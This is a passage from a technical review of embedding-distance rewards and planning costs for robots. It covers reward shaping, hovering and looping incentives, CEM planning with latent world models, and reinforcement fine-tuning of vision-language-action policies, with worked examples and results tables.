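The shaping term also gives a small reward for standing still. At a distance of 10, with γ = 0.98, the reward is −9.8 + 10 = 0.2 per step. Adding a large enough constant to the potential turns this reward into a penalty, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this can speed up learning. But in another of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, some agents with a narrow view got caught in loops, and shifting the potential did not stop this.

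### When hovering earns more than finishing

Some rewards use a similarity, such as a cosine, that is positive at every step. Suppose a robot near the goal earns 0.8 per step and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Hovering there for the whole episode earns 80. If finishing ends the episode at step 20, the robot earns only 16, so the bonus for finishing must exceed 64 to make it better than hovering. With a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the bonus must exceed about 31.

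*SCoCaT* (2026) proves a general version of this result for spacecraft docking, where the reward is not a learned distance. If entering the goal ends all further reward, hovering beside the goal earns more than entering it. One remedy is to let the episode continue after success. If the finished scene has a similarity of 1, finishing at step 20 and staying there earns 16 + 80 = 96, which is more than hovering earns.

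Using the negative distance as the reward creates the opposite incentive. At a distance of 5, the robot receives a reward of −5 for each further step, so it can benefit from any event that ends the episode, even a failure.

Waiting can also earn more reward than making steady progress over the same number of steps. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves this for software agents that carry out visual tasks and receive their current progress as a reward at each step. Over 20 steps, an agent that stays at 80% progress earns 16, while one that advances evenly and finishes at the last step earns 10.5.

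The change rule removes most of this incentive, because a robot that stays still earns nothing. But it can still discourage a risky final step. Suppose a robot at progress 0.8 must now insert a plug. If it succeeds, progress rises to 1 and stays there. If it drops the plug, progress falls to 0 and stays there. Under the change rule, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%, whereas if only success earned a reward, any chance would be worth taking.

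*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem a "semantic trap". Its reward comes from a vision-language model that compares images and estimates progress, not from an embedding distance, but the algebra is the same. The method adds potential-based shaping to a reward of 1 for success. It averaged 85.0% success on three real-robot tasks. Without the shaping, the average was 41.3%, and policies stalled in states that were nearly good enough.

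However, the success reward in their method comes from the same model, which triggers it when estimated progress reaches 0.95. The shaping guarantee therefore applies to success as the model estimates it, not to success in the true task. If an image wrongly scores 0.95, the robot still receives the success reward. A thresholded embedding distance would have the same weakness.

### Rewards predicted separately for each pair of frames

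The change rule gives each image one number and subtracts one image's number from another's. Some models instead take two images and predict the progress between them. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a prediction as the reward, and TimeRewarder does the same with predicted time. These predictions need not sum to zero when the robot returns to where it started. Suppose a model gives +0.10 for going from image A to B, +0.10 from B to C and −0.15 from C back to A. The robot earns 0.05 for each loop, so it can earn 5 by repeating the loop a hundred times.

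*ViStep-RL* proves that rewards cancel around every loop only if they are differences of a potential. The argument is short. Write F(x, y) for the reward for going from x to y, and choose any reference image z. If every loop sums to zero:

1. The loop from z to itself gives F(z, z) = 0.
2. Define h(x) = F(z, x). The loop from z to x and back gives F(x, z) = −h(x).
3. The loop z, x, y, z gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x).

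*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this requirement as additivity, meaning that progress from A to C must equal progress from A to B plus progress from B to C. If the predictions break this rule for even one set of three images, they cannot come from a potential.

Liu and colleagues train TimeRewarder on pairs in both orders, so its prediction for a reversed pair should be roughly the negative of the original. Going back and forth between two images then yields little or no net reward, but longer loops still can. If reversing a pair always flips the sign of its reward exactly, a loop that loses reward in one direction gains it in the other. A robot can exploit this only if it can physically complete the loop. A success bonus outweighs the gain only if it exceeds the reward the robot can collect by looping until time runs out.

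Comparing every image with the same fixed frame removes the problem, because each image then has a single value. Tan and colleagues combine this approach with step-by-step predictions by averaging three progress estimates: a running total of changes, a comparison with the starting images and a comparison with the goal. In the tests where the average scored 85.0%, the running total alone scored 70.0%, the start comparison 65.7% and the goal comparison 62.5%. With either fixed comparison, the changes around a loop add up to zero, but both scored lower than the running total, so consistency alone doesn't make a reward accurate.

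### Choosing the goal

Ma and colleagues allow either one goal image or a set. If the reward uses squared distance, measuring the distance to the average of the goal embeddings ranks states in the same order as averaging the distances to each goal image. This works well when the images show the same finished state with small variations. But if a mug may end up on either of two shelves, the average may be closest to the embedding of an image with the mug between the shelves. Using the distance to the nearest goal image avoids this problem.

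A goal image from a different camera position can weaken the reward even if the encoder represents the task correctly. Suppose the unfinished task contributes a distance of 3 and the change of view contributes 10 in a perpendicular direction. The total distance is √(9 + 100) = 10.44. Finishing the task lowers it only to 10, so the robot gains 0.44 instead of 3. Squared distance falls from 109 to 100, the same drop of 9 as without the mismatch. Training with two cameras, as Sermanet and colleagues did, is meant to reduce the distance that the change of view adds.

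The arm's pose in the goal picture can create a false target. Suppose the arm's pose contributes 8 to the distance and the open drawer contributes 3, again in unrelated directions, for a total of 8.54. Moving the arm to its pose in the picture lowers the distance to 3, about 65% of the way to zero, without touching the drawer. The arm must then leave that pose to reach the handle. If this adds an arm distance of 4, the total rises to 5 before the drawer has moved. Photographing the goal without the arm removes the false target but leaves a mismatch throughout the task, as a wrong camera position does.

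Stating the goal as a sentence avoids having to specify a pose or a view. However, the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) calls the similarity between an image and a sentence a semantic prior rather than calibrated progress. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) instead predicts a goal embedding from the sentence. On a recorded episode of the simulated task "Lock the window", its reward had a VOC of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for Robo-Dopamine. A recorded episode doesn't test whether the reward would guide the robot back from a mistake.

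### Intermediate goals for long tasks

A single goal image works poorly when the robot must first make the scene look less like the goal. To put a cup in a closed drawer, the robot has to open the drawer, although the goal image shows it closed. Adding an intermediate image of the open drawer solves this, but switching goals can lower the reward. If the robot is 0.5 from the first goal and 8 from the second, reaching the first drops its reward from −0.5 to −8 under the negative distance rule. The robot may therefore earn more by hovering just short of the first goal forever.

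Including the remaining stages in the potential removes the jump:

Φ(o) = −[d(o, g₁) + d(g₁, g₂) + …]

The potential is −(0.5 + 8) = −8.5 just before the switch and −8 just after, so completing the stage now increases the potential. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) instead adds a positive amount to the potential for every milestone the robot reaches. It includes the milestones in the state so that the shaping guarantee still applies. These additions also guide the robot where the rest of the potential is flat.

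Both approaches depend on identifying which stage the robot has reached. Liang and colleagues identify this as the critical step in rewards that divide a task into stages, because a system that gets the stage wrong measures progress against the wrong goal. The system must also be able to return to an earlier stage. If the robot drops the cup after the system has counted it as placed, and the stage count can only go up, the robot will be led to close an empty drawer.

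## Planning with the distance inside a learned world model

Ma and colleagues planned with VIP by running the candidate action sequences in the simulator itself. A real robot can instead use a world model, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action. The planner measures the distance from the predicted embedding to the goal embedding, without producing an image. The encoder may place the wrong images near the goal, and the world model adds a second source of error because it may predict an embedding that the actions won't produce.

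### The cross-entropy method

The planning loop has six steps:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Propose a set of action sequences, each H actions long.
3. For each sequence, let the world model predict one step at a time, feeding each prediction back in, until it reaches a final embedding ẑ.
4. Score the sequence by the distance between ẑ and φ(g).
5. Use the best sequences to propose better ones, and repeat from step 3.
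6. Execute the first action or the first few, take a new image and start again.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is the usual rule for step 5. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) describes a version in which the planner keeps a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the action sequence. In each round, it draws N sequences from bell curves with these values and keeps the K sequences that end nearest the goal. It then uses the means and standard deviations of those K sequences for the next round. After the last round, the planner returns the mean sequence.

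Suppose a plan is a single number and the goal is at 7. The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and draws −6, −3, 0, 2, 4 and 8. Their distances from the goal are 13, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1. It keeps the two closest, 4 and 8, so the next round has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A typical configuration draws 300 action sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and runs for 30 rounds, which takes 9,000 imagined rollouts per decision.

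All candidates start from the same image, so the final distance and the total change in distance rank them identically. Errors in the distance still matter, because the search narrows around the candidates that score best.

### World models that plan this way

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of a video model from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), follows this loop with CEM and executes only the first action before planning again. It sums the absolute differences between the predicted features and the goal image's features instead of using straight-line distance.

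DINO-WM takes its embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trains only the predictor. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. With 14 by 14 patches and 384 numbers per patch, one embedding has 75,264 numbers.

LeWorldModel makes do with 192. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together by minimising

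‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg

where z is the real next embedding and ẑ the predicted one. With the prediction error alone, the encoder could give every image the same embedding and make prediction trivial. SIGReg prevents this by penalising embeddings that depart from a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The whole model has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders. Among the published scores that Bai and Xiong collect, LeWorldModel reaches 96% on Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, against 74% for DINO-WM. DINO-WM leads by 86% to 74% at moving a cube with a simulated arm.

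*RoboJEPA* reports the most extensive results on real robots. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe up to 8 billion parameters and trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They then used the model to plan actions for a Franka arm with two cameras, giving it a single image of the final state and no intermediate goals. They compared it with two vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained policies that map images and an instruction to actions.

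| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST (VLA) | Sentence | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Sentence | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues caution that the VLAs were trained differently and given a different kind of goal, so the comparison is rough. The largest model took several seconds to plan a multi-step motion. To make a goal image, someone had to run the arm through a preset motion and place the object in its grasp by hand.

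In their simulated pushing task, the arm starts in exactly the pose it has in the goal image, so it must leave that pose, push the object and return. This tests whether a planner can get past the false target that the arm's pose creates. No model trained with less than about 10²² operations succeeded, even though any movement of the object towards its target counted as success. On a task with an obstacle, extra compute helped reliably only after the researchers trained the models on imagined rollouts of 10 steps instead of 2.

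All these models share one frozen encoder, so the distance between two real images was the same for every model size. Larger models made better predictions, and planning improved as the predictions did.

### When moving away looks like progress

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a case where better prediction would not have helped. (Joyjeet Singh is an independent researcher who had no part in the work on success classifiers.) In TwoRoom, a simulated floor plan where an agent moves between two rooms through a door, a reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away.

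The world model seems an unlikely cause of the planning failures, even though its errors add up over a long rollout. Singh fed it recorded actions and compared its error with the error from assuming that nothing moves. The model's error was 9% of that baseline after 25 steps, the length of the planning horizon, and 19% after 75 steps.

Singh then encoded 7,140 pairs of real positions and compared their embedding distances with their true distances.

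| True distance (arena units) | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Most of the rise in embedding distance happens within the first 40 units from the goal. The embedding distance is nearly flat from about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so a planner can reduce it by moving away from a distant goal. This fits the failed episodes, since in 26 of the 37 the agent finished farther from the goal than it started, typically 1.4 times as far.

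The embedding did contain the agent's position. A linear readout, which takes weighted sums of the embedding's 192 numbers, recovered it with an average error of 1.72 units. Singh therefore kept the world model unchanged and tried two other cost functions. One is the straight-line distance between the readout's positions. The other is the output of a small network trained, without position labels, to predict how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. Each success rate below comes from 50 episodes.

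| Cost | Price of a pair across the wall, relative to an equally distant pair in one room | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared embedding distance | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

With a budget of 50 steps instead of 150, planning with the learned cost still reached 92% of the far goals, against 20% for the embedding distance. The learned cost predicts spatial distance less accurately than the position readout does, and Singh attributes its better planning to the extra cost it assigns to crossing the wall. This explanation is plausible, but the two costs differ by only five episodes on far goals. Both outperform the original cost by far too much for chance to explain.

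Across four trained models, success on far goals rose with the rank correlation between embedding distance and true distance. The models with correlations of 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42 had success rates of 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. Singh adds that models with more accurate predictions succeeded less often, but the reported figures don't support this, because the most accurate model came third rather than last.

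All of this comes from one author's work in one toy environment, with one training run per model, but the failure on far goals has independent support. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, also ran CEM on LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, and it reached 13.3% of goals 100 steps away. Replacing the distance with a learned estimate of the remaining steps raised this to 73.0%. The same change made no real difference with PLDM, another small world model (52.0% before and 49.3% after), so the distance isn't always what limits planning.

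### Real and imagined embeddings

Singh repeated the repair on the weights that Maes and colleagues released. Embedding distances computed with these weights level off and fall in almost the same way, and planning with them reached 14% of the far goals. This time the simpler cost worked better: using decoded positions raised success to 70%, while using the learned number of steps raised it only to 34%.

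Singh fitted the learned cost to embeddings of real frames, but a planner applies it to embeddings that the world model predicts. This hardly mattered on the first model, because its predictions stayed close to real embeddings. On the released weights the predictions drift further, and the cost's average error rose from 10.4 frames on real embeddings to 18.0 on predicted ones. A linear readout also receives unfamiliar inputs, but its errors tend to grow more gradually than those of a network with several layers.

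After training on imagined embeddings as well, the error was 7.4 frames on real embeddings and 8.2 on imagined ones, so the mismatch between them was mostly gone. Singh's abstract attributes the 34% score to a cost fitted to real frames, but that score was measured after this retraining.

The remaining problem may come from the choice of imagined embeddings used to train the cost. Singh generated them by feeding recorded actions to the world model, but CEM tries action sequences that nobody recorded and keeps those with the lowest cost. The average error on recorded behaviour is therefore a poor guide to the error on the few sequences CEM keeps.

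### Why good prediction doesn't make a good distance

Sommer and Schilling prove that even a perfect world model does not determine the distances between embeddings. Suppose goals A and B are offset from the current embedding by (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we multiply the first number of every embedding by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, each prediction is exactly as good as before, but A is now ten times as far away as B. Multiplying the second number instead makes B ten times as far away as A.

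SIGReg rules out this particular stretch if the encoder satisfies it exactly, because it demands equal spread in all directions. Equal spread has a cost of its own, though. If the agent's position takes up two of 192 equally spread directions, it accounts for about 1% of the average squared distance. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove that a linear readout can recover the state perfectly while the state has almost no effect on the distance. (JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture, is the family to which LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 belong.)

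The flattening has a simple statistical explanation. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, write the average squared distance between frames k steps apart as

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k)

B depends on the averages and spreads of the two sets of frames, and q measures how much the embeddings vary together. In recordings from two other simulated environments, B hardly changed with k, and q changed less and less as the gap grew. The distance therefore levels off once a larger gap no longer makes two frames less related.

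The height of the plateau in TwoRoom fits this account. If SIGReg reaches its target, two unrelated embeddings of 192 numbers lie about √(2 × 192) ≈ 19.6 apart, and Singh measured about 20. Distant goals may therefore look alike because the training objective makes unrelated images equally distant. This doesn't explain why the distance falls after the plateau, and Singh doesn't explain it either.

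### Repairs that reshape the embedding

One group of repairs keeps the straight-line distance and trains a better encoder for it. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, add a penalty for bends in the path that a recording traces through the embedding space:

1 − cos(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, zₜ₊₂ − zₜ₊₁)

If every step points the same way and has the same length, the distance between two frames is proportional to the number of steps between them. If the path curves, the straight-line distance is shorter than the path, so frames many steps apart look closer than they are.

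The main planner improves one action sequence by gradient descent on the distance, which takes less compute than CEM but gets stuck more easily. With DINOv2 features and a small trainable layer on top, straightening raised the success rate of a single plan in a U-shaped maze from 44% to 94%. With replanning after each action, success rose from 81% to 100%. In a larger maze with the goal 50 steps away, straightening raised success from 48% to 99% for an encoder trained from scratch. On Push-T at that range, the encoder's success rose only from 29% to 33%, and some of the imagined rollouts no longer matched what really happened.

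The value-trained encoders of Destrade and colleagues also belong to this group. With a straight-line distance, they did better than an encoder trained for prediction in the room with a dividing wall (63% against 55%) but worse in the mazes (49% against 54%). The quasimetric version did best in both settings. Adding the prediction loss to the encoder's training made planning worse in the walled room with either distance, so the properties that make an encoder's embeddings easy to predict may differ from those that make them easy to plan with.

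Hu, Zheng and colleagues add a loss to LeWorldModel that raises the correlation between embedding distances and differences in the true state, such as an object's position and angle. Their method, SCALE, needs that state during training but plans from images alone. They also trained a control whose encoder is only trained to make the state readable. The table gives success rates averaged over five search budgets. The planner is a CEM variant that reuses good sequences from earlier rounds.

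| Task | LeWorldModel | With readable state | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| TwoRoom | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

SCALE improved on LeWorldModel in every task, though the gains were modest, ranging from 2.5 to 10.2 points. In TwoRoom the control gained almost nothing, which supports the view that having the position in the embedding isn't enough.

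A world model with a better embedding distance can still plan worse. On Push-T, DINO-WM's embedding distances had a rank correlation of 0.70 with differences in the true state, compared with 0.13 for LeWorldModel, yet DINO-WM planned worst of the four models. Its relative prediction error was about eight times LeWorldModel's.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues also derive a bound that separates the two errors. For M candidates, the chosen one's squared distance to the goal in the true state exceeds the best candidate's by at most

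2s√(M(1 − ρ)) + a term for prediction error

where ρ is the correlation between the squared distances in the embedding and in the true state, and s is the standard deviation of the latter. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, this still allows an excess of about 3.5 standard deviations. It is a worst case, but it grows with the number of candidates, so a high correlation gives less protection the harder the planner searches.

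### Repairs that learn a separate cost

The other group leaves the world model unchanged and replaces the cost that the planner minimises. Time-to-Goal, Yu and Ye's method, trains a small network f on LeWorldModel's embeddings. A triplet loss takes a frame and two later ones, and trains f to place the one nearer in time closer to the first frame. The planner then uses the straight-line distance between the outputs of f, so the "separate cost" is a distance in a second embedding built on the first.

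Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%, with the same style of gradient-based planning as the straightening work. The largest gains came in navigation, such as from 18.0% to 58.7% for a four-legged robot in a maze. Success on Push-T rose only from 40.0% to 51.3%. On the cube task, Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon, so that gain isn't due to the learned cost alone, but leaving that task out barely changes the average. Like Singh's first learned cost, this one was trained only on real embeddings, but the gains were still large.

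The planner's success depends on which imagined embeddings it scores. When Yu and Ye averaged the cost over the whole imagined path instead of measuring it only at the end, success on the cube task fell to 4.0%. Reaching for the cube and preparing the grasp don't yet bring the scene closer to the goal image, so the planner avoided them.

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* handles distant goals by having its world model also predict a series of intermediate embeddings from a sentence. The planner scores a path by the distance from each of these embeddings to the nearest point on the path. Like midpoint planning, this always gives the planner a nearby target.

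Bai and Xiong provide the most direct comparison between the two approaches. They trained LeWorldModel together with a directed cost that estimates the number of steps to the goal, then planned with either the learned cost or the straight-line distance, using the same weights. In TwoRoom, the learned cost reached 100% and the straight-line distance 99%. On Push-T, the learned cost reached 69%, compared with 86% for the straight-line distance, even though the learned cost ordered frames by time more accurately.

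Nearly all the failures with the learned cost came after the robot had touched the block. Getting the block into its final pose takes small corrections, and Bai and Xiong argue that the straight-line distance between embeddings preserves this local detail better than the learned cost, which estimates elapsed time. Switching from the learned cost to the straight-line distance near contact gave 78% success, still worse than using the straight-line distance throughout. Sommer and Schilling's learned cost also hurt planning on the two-joint arm, lowering CEM's success rate with LeWorldModel from 98.7% to 88.0%.

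These results don't settle whether it is better to learn a cost on top of a frozen embedding or to reshape the embedding itself. Singh's repair and Time-to-Goal show that a frozen embedding often already contains the information for much better planning, which makes retraining unnecessary for far goals in simple environments. But a learned cost adds a network that the planner can push outside its training data, and it has done worse where precision matters. Reshaping avoids the extra network but requires retraining the world model and, for SCALE, knowing the true state. Bai and Xiong's cube result suggests combining the two approaches, since training with the temporal cost and then planning with the straight-line distance gave 82.2%, against 68.0% for plain LeWorldModel. So far, the evidence for all these repairs comes from simulation.

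Neither approach helps when the world model predicts the wrong outcome. Sommer and Schilling replaced CEM with a network that learns to improve plans inside the world model and needs 9 imagined rollouts per decision instead of 9,000. It succeeded in 92.7% of cube episodes with goals 25 steps away, where doing nothing succeeds in 56%. In some of the failures, the gripper missed the cube but LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would move with it anyway. The planner had learned to rely on such grasps because it trained against that world model. Sommer and Schilling then ran the planner, retrained the world model on what really happened and retrained the planner. This raised success to 95.0% and made the false grasps much rarer, though some remained.

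## Training robot policies on embedding distances

A planner has to search again at every decision. Training a policy on the distance moves that computation to training, so the robot can act without searching. In recent work the policy is usually a VLA that has already imitated demonstrations and succeeds at least some of the time, so the reward has to improve behaviour it already has.

In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

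A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in the others less likely. With a sparse reward of 1 for success and three successes in eight attempts, each of the five failures gets an advantage of −0.77, however close it came to succeeding. An embedding distance can rank the failures, but it has to be measured from a reference, which can be the goal image or something else.

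### Distance to a goal image

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a VLA inside a world model, with the negative squared distance to the goal embedding as the reward. It also proposes keeping imagined rollouts short and the policy close to its pretrained behaviour, so that the policy has less chance to exploit the world model's errors.

*NORA-1.5* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) tested a more cautious version. For each recorded scene, the policy proposes several sequences of five actions, and a world model based on V-JEPA 2 predicts the embedding at the end of each. The reward is the negative distance from that prediction to the goal embedding. Training with direct preference optimisation then makes the higher-scoring sequence in each pair more likely relative to the other. The paper also tested a nearer target, the demonstration's frame five actions later, and a reward for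 staying close to the demonstrated actions. The table gives success rates in SimplerEnv, a simulator designed to resemble real robot scenes, and on a real arm.

| Reward used to rank the actions | Simulation, matched to real images | Simulation, varied scenes | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 77.9% | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| Distance to final image | 76.4% | 72.5% | – |
| Distance to nearer image | 78.7% | 72.2% | – |
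| Closeness to demonstrated actions | 81.2% | 72.5% | 57.7% |
| Final image and actions | 82.8% | 71.9% | 61.5% |
| Nearer image and actions | 79.0% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

Using only the distance to the final image as the reward slightly lowered the success rate in the first test. Five actions change little in a long task, and embedding distances often vary little far from the goal, so much of the ranking may have been noise. The largest drop, from 78.7% to 73.9%, came in a task where the robot must move one object near another without hitting obstacles. Hung and colleagues suspect that a purely goal-directed reward doesn't account for the obstacles.

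On the real arm, imitation succeeded in 74 of 130 trials, the action reward alone in 75, and the action reward combined with the embedding distance to the nearer image in 91. The embedding distance therefore helped, but the target image was only five actions away.

### Distance to successful attempts

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, measure a failed attempt against the policy's own successes. The reward needs no goal image and no further demonstrations:

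1. The simulator labels every attempt in the batch as a success or a failure.
2. V-JEPA 2, with no further training, turns the video of each attempt into a single embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups successful embeddings that lie close together. It does not need to know the number of groups beforehand, so two ways of doing the task, such as moving either of two objects first, can form separate groups.
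4. For each failure, d is the squared distance to the nearest group's centre.
5. A success earns 1. A failure earns 0.8 · σ(−(d − d̄)/s), where d̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of d over the failures, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The paper omits the minus sign from the last formula, which would give higher rewards to failures further from success, but its text describes the version above. The invented example below has three successes and five failures.

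| Attempt | d | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each success | – | 1 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| Failure 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.06 | −0.77 |
| Failure 2 | 4 | 0.54 | −0.28 | −0.77 |
| Failure 3 | 6 | 0.40 | −0.70 | −0.77 |
| Failure 4 | 8 | 0.26 | −1.12 | −0.77 |
| Failure 5 | 10 | 0.16 | −1.45 | −0.77 |

Training updates the policy with GRPO. For each action, it compares the probability under the new policy with the probability under the policy that made the attempts, and raises the new probability if the advantage is positive or lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a small factor in one update, and a KL penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy. All actions in an attempt share one advantage, so even a good grasp becomes less likely if the attempt ends badly.

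The normalisation compares failures only with one another. If there are two, their rewards are always 0.58 and 0.22, whether both nearly succeeded or both missed the object entirely. A failure can also get a positive advantage, as the closest one does in the table. With one success and seven evenly spaced failures, three of the failures would get one. This is useful early in training, when there is little else to learn from, but it also means a misleading distance does the most harm when successes are rare.

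Fei and colleagues plot one failed attempt in which the robot put a mug in the right place and then knocked it over on release. Because the embedding covers the whole video, such an attempt can look like a success for nearly its full length. Its reward still can't exceed 0.8, and the method relies on the simulator's labels, not the distance, to decide which attempts become the reference points it measures from.

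The main tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 manipulation tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the camera, lighting and layout. The policy first imitated one demonstration per task.

| Training | LIBERO | LIBERO, long tasks | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 48.9% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| All demonstrations | 91.0% | 86.5% | 51.1% |
| One demonstration, then SRPO | 99.2% | 98.6% | 59.6% |

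Reaching these LIBERO scores took 59 to 219 updates per group of ten tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, success under camera changes was still only 17.1%. Including altered scenes in training raised the overall LIBERO-Plus score from 30.7% to 82.1%, compared with 73.0% for imitating all the demonstrations.

Most of the improvement on LIBERO probably comes from practice rather than from the distance, since other VLAs trained with GRPO on success labels alone had already reached 96.9% to 98.0%. The distance mainly made learning faster, especially on long tasks. Fei and colleagues also varied the distance's weight (0.8 in the formula). A weight of 0 gave the worst result and 0.8 the best, ahead of 1.

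The choice of encoder mattered too. With pixel distance the policy learned slowly, and with ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, it stopped improving at about 85%. V-JEPA 2 also had the best VOC on recorded successes, at 0.998 against 0.957 for ImageBind. But a high VOC should be easy to get on this test, which compares a growing clip with the complete video. As the clip includes more of that video, the distance should fall for almost any reasonable encoder.

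In another test, the researchers replaced the fresh successes with 50 fixed expert recordings per task. The policy still learned faster than with GRPO at first, but levelled off at a lower score after nearly 1.4 times as many updates. They argue that fixed references become less informative as the policy finds its own ways of doing the task. Measuring the distance to the nearest single success instead of to a group's centre worked about equally well early on but fell behind later, when there were more successes to group. Both tests covered only one of the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

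Fei and colleagues avoided online practice on a real arm because of the safety risk and the time needed to reset the scene. Instead, they trained on recorded data, giving more weight to steps with larger gains in progress, much as VIP's drawer experiment did. Across five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard, this improved on plain imitation by an average of 66.8% with one VLA and 86.7% with another, presumably in relative terms. These results support using the distance to weight recorded steps, but they don't show what happens when a real robot practises to raise its score.

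### Distance to the training data

*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) measures the distance from the current image to the VLA's training images, rather than to a picture of success. The idea is that a robot in an unfamiliar scene has probably made a mistake.

The method changes one part of a training procedure that the company Physical Intelligence described in *π∗0.6* (2025). In that procedure, each step of a rollout earns a reward of −1, and a failed rollout gets a large extra penalty at the end. A value function learns to predict the total reward. Actions that led to a clearly higher total than predicted get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The VLA trains with these labels added to its instruction, and the robot then always runs with the positive label. In DistAL's version, 30% of the labels are positive.

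DistAL keeps the penalty for failure but replaces the cost of 1 per step with

s(o) = average of ‖φ(o) − φ(oⱼ)‖ over the ten nearest training images oⱼ

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The encoder φ is the VLA's own SigLIP encoder, frozen after the VLA's initial training.

This changes which successful route is best. Suppose a familiar route takes 100 steps with s = 0.1, and an unfamiliar shortcut takes 30 steps with s = 0.5. Under the original rule, their total penalties are 100 and 30, so the shortcut is better. With DistAL, the penalties are 10 and 15, so the familiar route is better.

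Before using the distance as a reward, O'Mahoney and Havoutis checked whether it predicts failure. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a larger average distance than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks, the distance scored 0.82. A generative model of the same embeddings scored 0.79, and the variation among the policy's proposed actions scored 0.58.

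The average was only 0.67 for single frames, and a reward is computed from single frames. The figure for whole rollouts may also be higher partly because of their length. The distance tends to grow during a rollout, so if failed rollouts run longer, they contain more of the later, less familiar frames.

The real-world tasks were pulling the lid off a pen and unplugging an ethernet cable, each with two arms. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations and then 50 labelled rollouts per task, and tested each policy 50 times.

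| | Pen lid | Ethernet cable |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, whole rollouts | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, single frames | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Success before further training | 42% | 46% |
| Success with the original reward | 48% | 72% |
| Success with DistAL | 52% | 87% |

The distance helped more with the cable than with the pen lid because it predicted failure better there. A cable left in its socket is visible, but a pen lid usually slips out of a grasp that looked correct, so the camera image gives no warning. Even for the cable, a 15-point gain over the original reward is only borderline evidence with 50 trials for each reward. The reported 87% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of trials out of 50.

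The two rewards were even closer in simulation. DistAL averaged 78.4% success across long LIBERO tasks and LIBERO-Plus, compared with 77.2% for the original reward and 75.1% for the untouched policy. DistAL did better than the original reward under camera changes (66.7% against 61.9%) and new textures (100% against 92.3%), but slightly worse under changed lighting. A harmless change of lighting also makes an image unfamiliar, so DistAL may have penalised good behaviour there. Both rewards made the policy much worse when the layout or the instruction's wording changed. With reworded instructions, for example, DistAL lowered success from 76.6% to 65.6%.

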